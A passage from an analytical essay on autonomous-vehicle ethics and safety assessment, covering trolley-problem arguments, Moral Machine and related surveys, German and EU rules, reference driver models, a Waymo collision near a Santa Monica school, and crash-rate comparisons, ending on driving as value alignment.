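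Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reply that even unlikely events will happen to a fleet of millions. That is a good reason to have some rule, but it doesn't justify spending much of a safety budget on it. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, critics of the philosophers whom Keeling quotes, are right that better safety is "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". In Santa Monica, driving about 1 mph slower would probably have prevented the collision, and no theory about whom to hit would have helped.

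### Could the car tell, and would its choice matter?

A self-driving car can only estimate where people are and who will die in a collision, whereas in a trolley problem both are known. Uber's software in Tempe repeatedly switched between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle, and the Cruise car in San Francisco placed a woman at its side when she was in front of it.

Such errors matter most for rules that sacrifice one person to save others. Suppose a car detects five people ahead and can save them only by swerving into a bystander, whom it will certainly kill. If the probability that the five are really there and really doomed is q, carrying on kills 5q people on average. Swerving kills one. It saves lives only when:

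5q > 1, so q > 20%

That standard is harder to meet than it sounds. In the earlier fleet example, only one alarm in 112 was genuine, so a car that swerved at every alarm would kill 112 bystanders to save five people. Braking at every alarm would cause some rear-end collisions.

The third premise has a similar weakness. A car swerving at the limit of its tyres' grip can't predict exactly where it will end up, or where the people around it will move. In Tempe, the planner briefly chose a path round Herzberg on the side she was walking towards. The car is therefore choosing how to divide risk between people.

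Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised this as one of their main objections in 2016. They also noted that the trolley driver decides alone and in an instant, while many people can spend years discussing how to program a car. And trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger, which matters both morally and legally after a real crash. These are good reasons not to apply an answer from the trolley problem directly to cars. But the time available to program a car strengthens the fourth premise, since a company that had years to think can't blame panic for its decision, as a driver could.

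### What trolley cases are good for

Keeling argues that the thought experiments are useful even if no car will ever face a trolley case. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law still describes the behaviour of many real gases. Similarly, he argues, a simplified case can show which features of an action make it right or wrong, and those features also occur in complicated real situations.

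A companion case to Foot's tram is a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. As with the tram, one person would die instead of five, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. Foot's explanation is that the tram driver chooses between killing one and killing five, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die. If she is right, the amount of harm can't be the only thing that matters.

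Keeling then applies the test to a driving case. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but sparing the crowd. A car that only minimised harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

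The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built would probably brake here too, but only because it counts collisions with the car and leaves out the one between the motorcycle and the crowd. Nobody chose that omission on moral grounds. Keeling's example makes it visible, and anyone writing a cost function has to decide whether to keep it.

His argument is less damaging to De Freitas and his co-authors, though. They call avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for a driver, which leaves room for other goals, but he treats this as a claim that nothing else matters morally.

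To answer the objection about risk, Keeling uses the standard formula for decisions under uncertainty. The car should take the action with the highest value of:

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or she stays on the kerb), and cr(ωᵢ) is its estimated probability. The outcome of the action in that world is xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is how good or bad that outcome is. Somebody has to decide u before it is useful to calculate an expected value, and trolley cases help with that decision.

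This shows that trolley cases are still relevant when outcomes are uncertain, but their use is limited. A case with certain outcomes can show that a feature matters, but it can't provide the number a planner needs to weigh that feature against a 2% chance of something worse. It also can't test whether people care how a risk is shared before anyone is hurt, and the equality term in Geisslinger's planner is there to account for that sharing. The comparison with physics is limited too, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but no instrument can measure the error in a moral principle.

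Keeling also rejects two objections about how anyone would use the answers. The first is that a network trained on examples can't consult a moral principle. That is true, but its developers can apply one when they choose what to reward and which test scenes it has to pass. The second is that a car's values should be a political compromise between the people it affects. Trolley cases can help those people work out what they think before they bargain, though not what compromise they should reach. Smith (2015) warns in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* that there isn't always one right choice in these designs, and that engineers shouldn't presume to know it. This warning applies to both sides of the dispute.

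### Approving of a car and wanting to own it

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015, each of 182 to 451 US residents, on what people want self-driving cars to do in these situations. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of lives saved.

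Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying one that minimised deaths at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that always protected its passengers. In the last survey, they were also less likely to buy a car if the government required it to minimise casualties, giving a median rating of 21, compared with 59 for a car without that requirement.

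Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which everybody would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects its owner. They warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could put people off self-driving cars, a safer technology, and so lead to more deaths than it prevented.

The warning depends on what people said about a hypothetical purchase. Someone who has just read about a car killing their family is thinking hard about an event they would barely consider in a showroom. Bonnefon and colleagues say that their results come from the very beginning of a public debate and may not last. The surveys also asked about buying a car, whereas a robotaxi passenger buys one trip. Passengers could still prefer a company that promised to put them first, so the incentive to make that promise remains.

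The answers also depend on which role people imagine themselves in. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants judged the same dilemmas as a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer. In the first experiment, those imagining themselves as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those imagining themselves as passengers were the least willing. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but the gap between passengers and the others never closed completely. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so neither set of answers is their real opinion.

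### The Moral Machine

The largest survey was an online game called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each user saw 13 accidents. In each one, the car could stay on course or swerve, and each choice would kill a different group of characters.

The game varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often users spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other factors. The difference for age was 0.49, so users spared the young in roughly three choices out of four. Users also strongly preferred sparing people over animals and more lives over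 fewer. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status.

The researchers then compared 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each, and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young, for women and for fit people were stronger here, and the preference for people over pets was weaker.

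Some differences were related to a country's economic and legal conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare characters of higher status. Both findings are a problem for programming local preferences into cars. Following the second preference would make cars in more unequal countries more likely to spare people of higher status.

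The users had chosen to play, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might adopt driverless cars first, and tell policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. They also acknowledge that players knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, which is unrealistic.

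### What people choose when equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine made users choose which group to save, with no option for those who thought a car should ignore sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the US and Britain. Half chose between two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and their answers closely matched those of Moral Machine users. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

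When people had only two options, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. In another of the studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% rejected the one that took account of personal features such as age, sex and status.

The Moral Machine's researchers replied that the wording had skewed the result. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed to their own data from 585,531 users, who had used sliders to set how much each factor should count, with the option of leaving any slider in the middle. On social status, users did move towards equality, which suggests that their choices in the game had reflected a bias they wouldn't defend. On age, they still favoured the young. But the sliders started from positions based on each user's earlier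 choices, which may have kept the final settings closer to those choices.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that a rule to treat people equally doesn't tell a car whom to hit when it must hit either a man or a woman. So they offered 102 people three rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants picked the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

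Age was again the exception, and the figures for it show how much the wording matters:

| Study | How it described the equal option | Share choosing it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat the lives of both groups equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

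The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But a government would expect public support for banning age as a factor if it relied on the first row, and opposition from most people if it relied on the last.

### What a survey can justify

Manufacturers and governments can use surveys to anticipate what will cause outrage. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash if a car kills a child to spare an older person, and their data are a good reason to prepare an explanation. Surveys can also show agreement that persists across different methods. For example, support for ignoring people's sex was 98% and 93% in Bigman and Gray's first two studies and 90% in a later study by Paulo and colleagues.

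A survey can't show that the popular answer is right. Moral Machine users spared dogs more readily than criminals, a preference Goodall called unethical in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Bigman and Gray argue that if the game had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to program cars with that bias.

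Researchers still use the averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how closely their choices match the human averages, so a model that ignored sex and social status would score lower.

### Five rules and one crash

An invented case shows where the main candidate rules disagree. A car with one occupant is travelling at 45 mph when two people step into its lane 25 metres ahead. If it brakes, it will hit them at about 26 mph. It has just enough room to swerve instead, either left into a stone wall or right onto a pavement where a woman is walking. These are the risks:

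| | Brake in lane | Hit the wall | Mount the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | **0.02** | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Two people in the road, combined | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.40 | **0.35** |

*Protect the occupant.* Under this rule, the car brakes and hits the two people. That resembles ordinary driving, but the rule produces worse behaviour in other situations. If a fallen concrete slab blocked the lane instead, braking might put the occupant at a risk of 0.30, and the car would mount the pavement to reduce that to 0.05. It would transfer a risk of its own journey to a pedestrian. A manufacturer may well owe its passengers special care, and it can fairly provide that through seat belts and a strong passenger compartment, but not by steering at pedestrians.

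Under the rule *minimise total injury*, the car mounts the pavement. This option is better than the wall by only 0.05, so a small error in the estimates could reverse the choice.

The rule *never redirect harm to bystanders* stops the car from swerving onto the pavement. If the car otherwise minimises injury, it hits the wall. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a stricter version, in which a car shouldn't swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He argues that even people who would divert the trolley should accept this, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. If passengers count among the "others", his version also forbids swerving into the wall.

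*Brake in lane.* The car brakes, whoever is inside or outside it.

The car could choose at random, with an equal chance of each option. The average total is then about 0.46. Nobody is singled out, but the car will sometimes take an option already known to be the worst. People nearby also can't predict what the car will do, and engineers can't easily check whether it did what it should have.

Braking in lane is still the best default for the cars now on the road, even though it has the highest total in this example. It relies on the fewest estimates, which is also why it is best in a scene the car doesn't understand. If the car has mistaken steam for people, hitting the wall or mounting the pavement could kill somebody without saving anyone. A car that brakes in a straight line is also easier to dodge. The one obvious exception is that the car should steer into space it has good reason to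 believe is empty. Developers who want a wider exception should first have to show, from recorded near misses, how often their cars' estimates of such choices were right.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

The philosopher Patrick Lin invented a case that raises a problem with designing cars to minimise injury. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes that rider more likely to survive, so a car designed to minimise injury would hit the person who took more care.

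Lin's case supports two objections, and they aren't equally strong. One is that riders would stop wearing helmets. Suppose a crash causes a harm of 0.5 with a helmet and 0.7 without. A rider who has N ordinary crashes saves 0.2 × N by wearing one. If cars also redirect T extra crashes towards helmeted riders, those cost 0.5 × T. The helmet stops being worthwhile only when:

0.5 × T > 0.2 × N, so T > 0.4 × N

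To cancel out the protection a helmet gives, cars would have to deliberately hit helmeted riders twice for every five collisions those riders would have had anyway. Cars would rarely have to choose whom to hit, so a sensible rider would still wear a helmet.

The fairness objection doesn't depend on how often the case arises. A rider who bought protection for herself has reason to complain if the car chooses to hit her because she is better protected. Bonnefon and colleagues ask a related question, whether a car should avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall because its passenger is more likely to survive the crash. Swerving would also put the passenger at risk because they are better protected, but some people find this easier to accept because the passenger's own car created part of the danger.

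A designer can remove the problem by calculating every motorcyclist's harm as if they wore the same equipment. The two riders then score equally, and the car brakes in its lane. This adds 0.2 to the harm whenever the car would otherwise have hit the helmeted rider. That seems acceptable in a case this rare, and the perception software no longer has to detect a helmet in half a second.

### What German and European rules say

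Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave the first official answer in 2017, in a list of 20 rules. As Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, under these rules licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise at least to reduce harm overall.

Three of the rules deal with unavoidable collisions. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under Rule 8, a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. It does not rule out programming that reduces the number of people injured.

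Germany made part of the code binding in 2021, in section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act. The Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account, with human life first. When it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

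In the invented crash, the Act would bar the car from checking who was older. The Act doesn't specify whether two lives count for more than one, so it wouldn't settle the choice between the lane, the wall and the pavement. Rule 9 of the earlier code is a reason against choosing the pavement, since the woman had no part in the danger. Neither text settles Lin's case, because a helmet is equipment and may not count as a personal characteristic.

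The ban on using age is the better rule for a car, even though it conflicts with what most Moral Machine users chose. A law that ranked people by age would have to specify how large an age difference matters, and the software would have to estimate people's ages in a fraction of a second. A car can protect children by slowing down outside schools, which puts nobody else in danger.

The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles repeat the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and add that a vehicle must not put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside. A car therefore may not follow a rule of protecting its occupants first, although it may still brake in its lane for other reasons. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human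 drivers. The international standard ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations in designing the car's decision process but does not prescribe what the car should decide.

An expert group advising the European Commission took a different approach in 2020, treating dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management, according to Geisslinger and colleagues. On this view, every change in a car's speed or position shifts a little risk from one person to another, and a choice between two victims is the extreme form of this. A bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle, also shifts risk, without software or anyone having to choose a victim, because it protects the vehicle but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian.

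The expert group's view is the most useful of the official answers because it focuses on decisions that a car makes often. Suppose that driving 10 cm closer to cyclists, and further from oncoming traffic, lowers the risk of serious injury on each pass by one in 100 million for the car's occupants and raises it by two in 100 million for the cyclist. If a fleet passes 500 million cyclists a year, about five fewer occupants and ten more cyclists would be seriously injured each year. None of those passes would look like a dilemma, and a regulator could discover the shift in risk only by comparing injuries to occupants and cyclists across the whole fleet.

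## Judging whether the car decided well

Comparing injuries across a fleet shows how its cars do on average. Somebody investigating a single collision has to find out whether the car made a mistake, and at which moment. The questions are easiest to answer in the order in which the events happened:

1. **Was the speed reasonable before the hazard appeared?** The evidence is what the car could already detect, such as a school or a row of parked vans, and the speed the planner was aiming for.
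2. **Did the ADS detect the hazard in time?** The log shows when the sensors first registered it and when the software first treated it as an emergency. In Tempe, more than four seconds passed between the two.
3. **Was the response the best one available?** Engineers can replay the moment with other trajectories and compare the results.
4. **Was the car's conduct after the impact safe?** The Cruise car in San Francisco did much of its damage after it had first stopped.
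5. **Does the failure recur?** Fleet records and altered replays can show whether the same software makes the same mistake elsewhere.

The order matters because a car that approaches too fast can react perfectly and still hit somebody, and an assessor who starts with the reaction would find nothing wrong. The assessor must also judge the car only on the information available to it at the time, because a street seems more dangerous once the assessor knows that a child ran into it.

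### Reference drivers

An assessor needs a standard before calling a response late. A reference driver model can provide one by simulating how a competent, attentive person would react to the same event.

Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is always attentive, which no human driver is (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). The model's response time comes from recorded crashes and near-crashes. It is longer when a danger develops slowly than when one appears suddenly (Waymo, 2022). A second part of the model then simulates braking and steering.

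Scanlon and colleagues tested Waymo's software and the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts, another road user did something surprising and the Waymo car had to respond. Waymo's software prevented 12 of these collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

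A margin of two collisions is small, and Waymo built both the software and the model it was compared with. If the simulations are right, the NIEON result means that a sober person watching the road could have prevented most of those collisions.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. Test scenarios are grouped by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and the software has to do about as well as NIEON or better in each group. It may do worse in individual scenarios, partly because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for NIEON and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one. Waymo (2022) reported that its cars consistently matched or beat NIEON.

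Grouping prevents good results with other cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists, but it can still hide a narrower weakness. Suppose a group holds 200 pedestrian scenarios and a child steps out of a school queue in four of them. The software could fail all four and still pass the group. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they happen, so a pass doesn't predict a crash rate.

Regulators use reference drivers too. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on motorways. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), these systems must avoid every reasonably preventable collision, and the regulation determines which collisions are preventable by simulating whether a skilled and attentive human driver could avoid them.

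The regulation contains more than one model of a human driver. In a Japanese model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a vehicle is cutting in, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking force. In the Fuzzy Safety Model, which *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes, the driver brakes early and gently when a gap begins to look unsafe. This driver has already slowed down a little when the emergency starts, so they can avoid collisions that the driver in the Japanese model can't. Using the Fuzzy Safety Model therefore sets a stricter standard for the car, because more collisions count as "reasonably preventable".

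Engineers reduce a real cut-in to a few numbers before simulating it, and de Gelder and Op den Camp found that the choice of numbers also significantly affects the outcome. A manufacturer and a regulator who chose different numbers could therefore reach different verdicts with the same model driver.

Scanlon and colleagues object that fixed response times fit badly when events unfold differently from those in the original data. This is fair, but anyone can check a fixed time with a calculator. NIEON is more realistic but harder to audit, because applying it to some scenarios requires expert judgement.

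### The 14-mph claim

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said its car had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, presumably NIEON, a fully attentive human driver starting at the same speed would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The difference can be expressed as a delay. Assume that both brake at 8 m/s². A driver who is still doing 14 mph (6.26 m/s) at the point where the car was doing 6 mph (2.68 m/s) must have started braking later by:

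(6.26² − 2.68²) / (2 × 8) ≈ 2.0 metres

At 17 mph, that takes 0.26 seconds.

Slower brakes could produce the same gap. If the car braked at full force immediately, a driver who started braking at the same point but took 0.6 seconds to reach full force, as in the Japanese model, would also hit her at about 14 mph. Real cars also take time to build up braking force, so this probably explains only part of the difference. To separate the two effects, outsiders would need the response time and braking curve that Waymo used.

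A difference of a quarter of a second between the car and the human is believable, and may even be too small. Suppose the car took 0.3 seconds to react, as in the earlier stopping-distance examples. The girl was then about 5.4 metres away when she became visible, and the attentive human would have started braking after 0.56 seconds. Anybody who took more than 0.72 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph. That includes the driver in the Japanese model, who takes 1.15 seconds, although that model was designed for vehicles changing lanes on motorways, not for children.

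So the car probably did brake sooner than a person would have. But Waymo's comparison doesn't test whether a person would have been passing the queue at 17 mph in the first place. Scanlon and colleagues make clear that NIEON, the comparison's model of a human driver, copies the tested car's behaviour, including its speed, until the conflict starts. They list "managing occlusions" among the skills that the model leaves out.

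With the same assumptions about reactions and braking, other starting speeds give these impact speeds:

| Speed before she appeared | Waymo car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | stops | stops |
| 15 mph | stops | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

A person with slower reactions would not have touched her if they had passed the queue at 13 mph, but would have hit her without slowing down if they had been driving at the 25-mph limit. Waymo's claim is therefore good evidence about the car's braking, but it doesn't help us judge whether 17 mph was the right speed.

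A better comparison would start with the speeds at which careful people drive past that school at 8:30 in the morning. Waymo could probably estimate these from its own logs, because its cars measure the speeds of vehicles around them. It could then give each simulated human a speed from that range and report how many would have hit her, and how hard.

### After the impact

NHTSA is also investigating what the car did after it hit the girl. According to the NTSB, the remote worker who had called 911 directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. If so, the car avoided the Cruise car's mistake of moving before a person had assessed the situation. The investigators still need to find out what the worker could see, especially close to the car and underneath it.

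Reference driver models are little help with this part of the assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* describes an earlier incident in San Francisco, in which a cat sat under a Waymo car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure it out. The car then pulled away and killed the cat. Quick reactions would have made no difference. A human driver might well have wondered why somebody was crouching next to the car, but neither NIEON nor the lane-keeping models simulate that curiosity.

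### What the law and the engineering standards require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard that covers more than reaction time. It requires the government to write safety principles that apply the Act's "careful and competent" benchmark and aim to make British roads safer overall.

The phrase resembles the existing test for human drivers, who commit an offence if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. That test covers speed before an emergency. The Highway Code tells people to drive slowly past parked vehicles, so a driver who went too fast past a row of vans could still be criticised even if they braked quickly. An assessor applying the same test to a self-driving car would also have to judge its approach speed.

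The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025 and was still developing them at the start of 2026. The government aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The draft UN regulation on automated driving will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless too many parties object. It covers a much wider range of driving than Regulation 157, so regulators will have to decide what a competent driver does in situations that have no agreed model, such as driving on a street outside a school.

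Engineering standards ask the manufacturer to explain why the car is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, does this through a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. Part of one might read as follows:

- *Claim:* the car does not pose an unreasonable risk to children near schools.
- *Argument:* it recognises the places where children may be hidden, and slows enough to stop for them.
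- *Evidence:* map checks, simulated step-outs and measured speeds on real school streets.

After a collision, an assessor can look for the part that failed. The map might have left out a street, or the car might have recognised the danger but not slowed down. UL 4600 also calls for manufacturers to monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on the road. But it doesn't set a maximum speed for passing a school or an acceptable number of injuries, so a manufacturer can still use a well-organised safety case to defend a bad choice. The safety case's value depends on whether independent reviewers can challenge its claims.

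ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, also applies to the approach speed. In Santa Monica, an instruction to pass the queue at 17 mph could be such a hazard, and the developer should find as many of these situations as possible before they hurt anybody.

Kusano and colleagues summarise two kinds of pass mark offered by a related standard, ISO 34502. A developer can set an upper limit on how often cars across a fleet behave dangerously, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human could prevent. The second pass mark can be applied to a single event.

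### What the crash rates show

Waymo publishes more of the necessary data than its competitors. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and compares its crashes on surface streets with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study awaiting peer review as a preprint, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers.

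| Study and type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |
| Waymo, any injury | 82% lower | 79% to 85% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, pedestrian involved | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
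| Teoh and colleagues, cyclist involved | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Waymo's published percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes and 183 crashes with any injury. The first two intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

The intervals in the last two rows are wide because Teoh and colleagues found only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's larger dataset shows 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The two sets of results are compatible, because the independent study had too few cases to confirm or refute a reduction of that size for pedestrians, and it also counted cyclist crashes that caused no injuries.

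Two other comparisons point in the same direction. In a peer-reviewed study at 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars. Newer safety equipment in the Waymo cars therefore can't explain much of the difference. (Waymo collaborated on that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.)

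The main dispute is over how to make human and robotaxi records comparable. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading each robotaxi report and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This is subjective, and the reports come from the companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests that their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the companies' descriptions. The model identified the self-driving car in only seven of the 26 crashes where recorded contact points showed that it had struck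 the other vehicle. Human readers may do better, but the result is a reason to check descriptions against physical data.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. About half of the Waymo cars in the insurance institute's sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang, whose preprint covers all companies that report to NHTSA, calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. That doesn't affect the lower crash rate.

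The institute's data allow a rough check. Of 33 crashes with an occupied Waymo car, 15 involved an injury or were of unknown severity, compared with six of 31 with an empty one. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, the total number of such crashes would have been about 29 instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 over the same distance. Waymo's advantage would therefore still be large, at about 66% instead of 75%.

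A harder problem is that the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this rate doesn't by itself make a car "safe". The standard in British law is a careful and competent driver, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. Waymo gives the same reason for not comparing its crash rate with NIEON's. If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, an 82% reduction against the average would be a 64% reduction against them. If they had a fifth of the average rate, the fleet would be only about 10% better than them.

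On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are very probably involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. Analysts caution that these are all pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The figures can't be applied to other companies, snow or freeways.

### How a safer fleet can keep failing in one situation

When the insurance institute's study came out, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association said these technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video or an isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is the right way to judge whether a fleet causes fewer injuries overall, but a poor way to find a specific fault, because total injuries barely change when a car handles one rare situation badly.

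Take an invented fleet that drives 100 million miles, with injury rates close to Waymo's and the human ones. It meets a closed lane once every 20,000 miles, and one wrongful entry in 50 injures somebody:

| | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes elsewhere | 377 | 67 |
| Closed lanes encountered | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful entries | 5 | 100 |
| Injury crashes from those entries | 0.1 | 2 |
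| Total injury crashes | 377.1 | 69 |

The fleet is 20 times worse than people at closed lanes, yet it has 82% fewer injury crashes overall, whether or not crashes at closed lanes are counted. Chance alone could easily raise or lower the fleet's total by 15 crashes, so two more crashes would go unnoticed.

Road workers would notice the fault, because they bear nearly all of the extra danger while most of the benefit goes to other road users. The fault also persists until somebody repairs it, so if the fleet doubles its mileage, it will enter about 200 closed lanes instead of 100.

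California's freeway ban raises this issue. Potter cites both the DMV's finding of "recurrent incursions" and Waymo's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. These can both be true. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, so they don't cover how its cars behave at freeway roadworks, and the DMV was right to assess that separately.

The reasoning behind the 275-million-mile calculation also applies to closures. A fleet would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a wrongful entry to show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000. At one closure every 20,000 miles, that would take 60 million miles on unchanged software. Staged closures on a test track and altered replays could provide most of those trials much sooner, without putting a road crew at risk.

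## How far driving can be treated as value alignment

How a car handles a closed lane depends on what it recognises and what it prioritises. Researchers who treat driving as a value alignment problem focus on the priorities. They consider a car safe when its objective matches human values, so they see the developer's main task as specifying those values or getting the car to learn them. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues call this alignment essential as cars take on more decisions, and they build a formula for it from society's preferences.

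A good argument for treating driving as value alignment is that a planner chooses whatever its formula scores best, so improving the planner without fixing a bad formula makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Omissions from the formula also affect the planner's choices. For example, if the formula leaves out passengers' comfort, violent braking doesn't lower a plan's score.

### Where a car's objective comes from

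Designers can write the objective by hand. In reinforcement learning, they do this by choosing numerical rewards, such as points for progress and a penalty for a crash. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so the same mistakes can occur in a planner that scores trajectories. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) therefore extends its criticisms to modular systems.

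When a network learns to drive by imitation, nobody writes the objective down, so an engineer can't look up how heavily it weighs a cyclist's safety against a delay. The network picks up whatever the recorded drivers cared about, along with their habits and mistakes.

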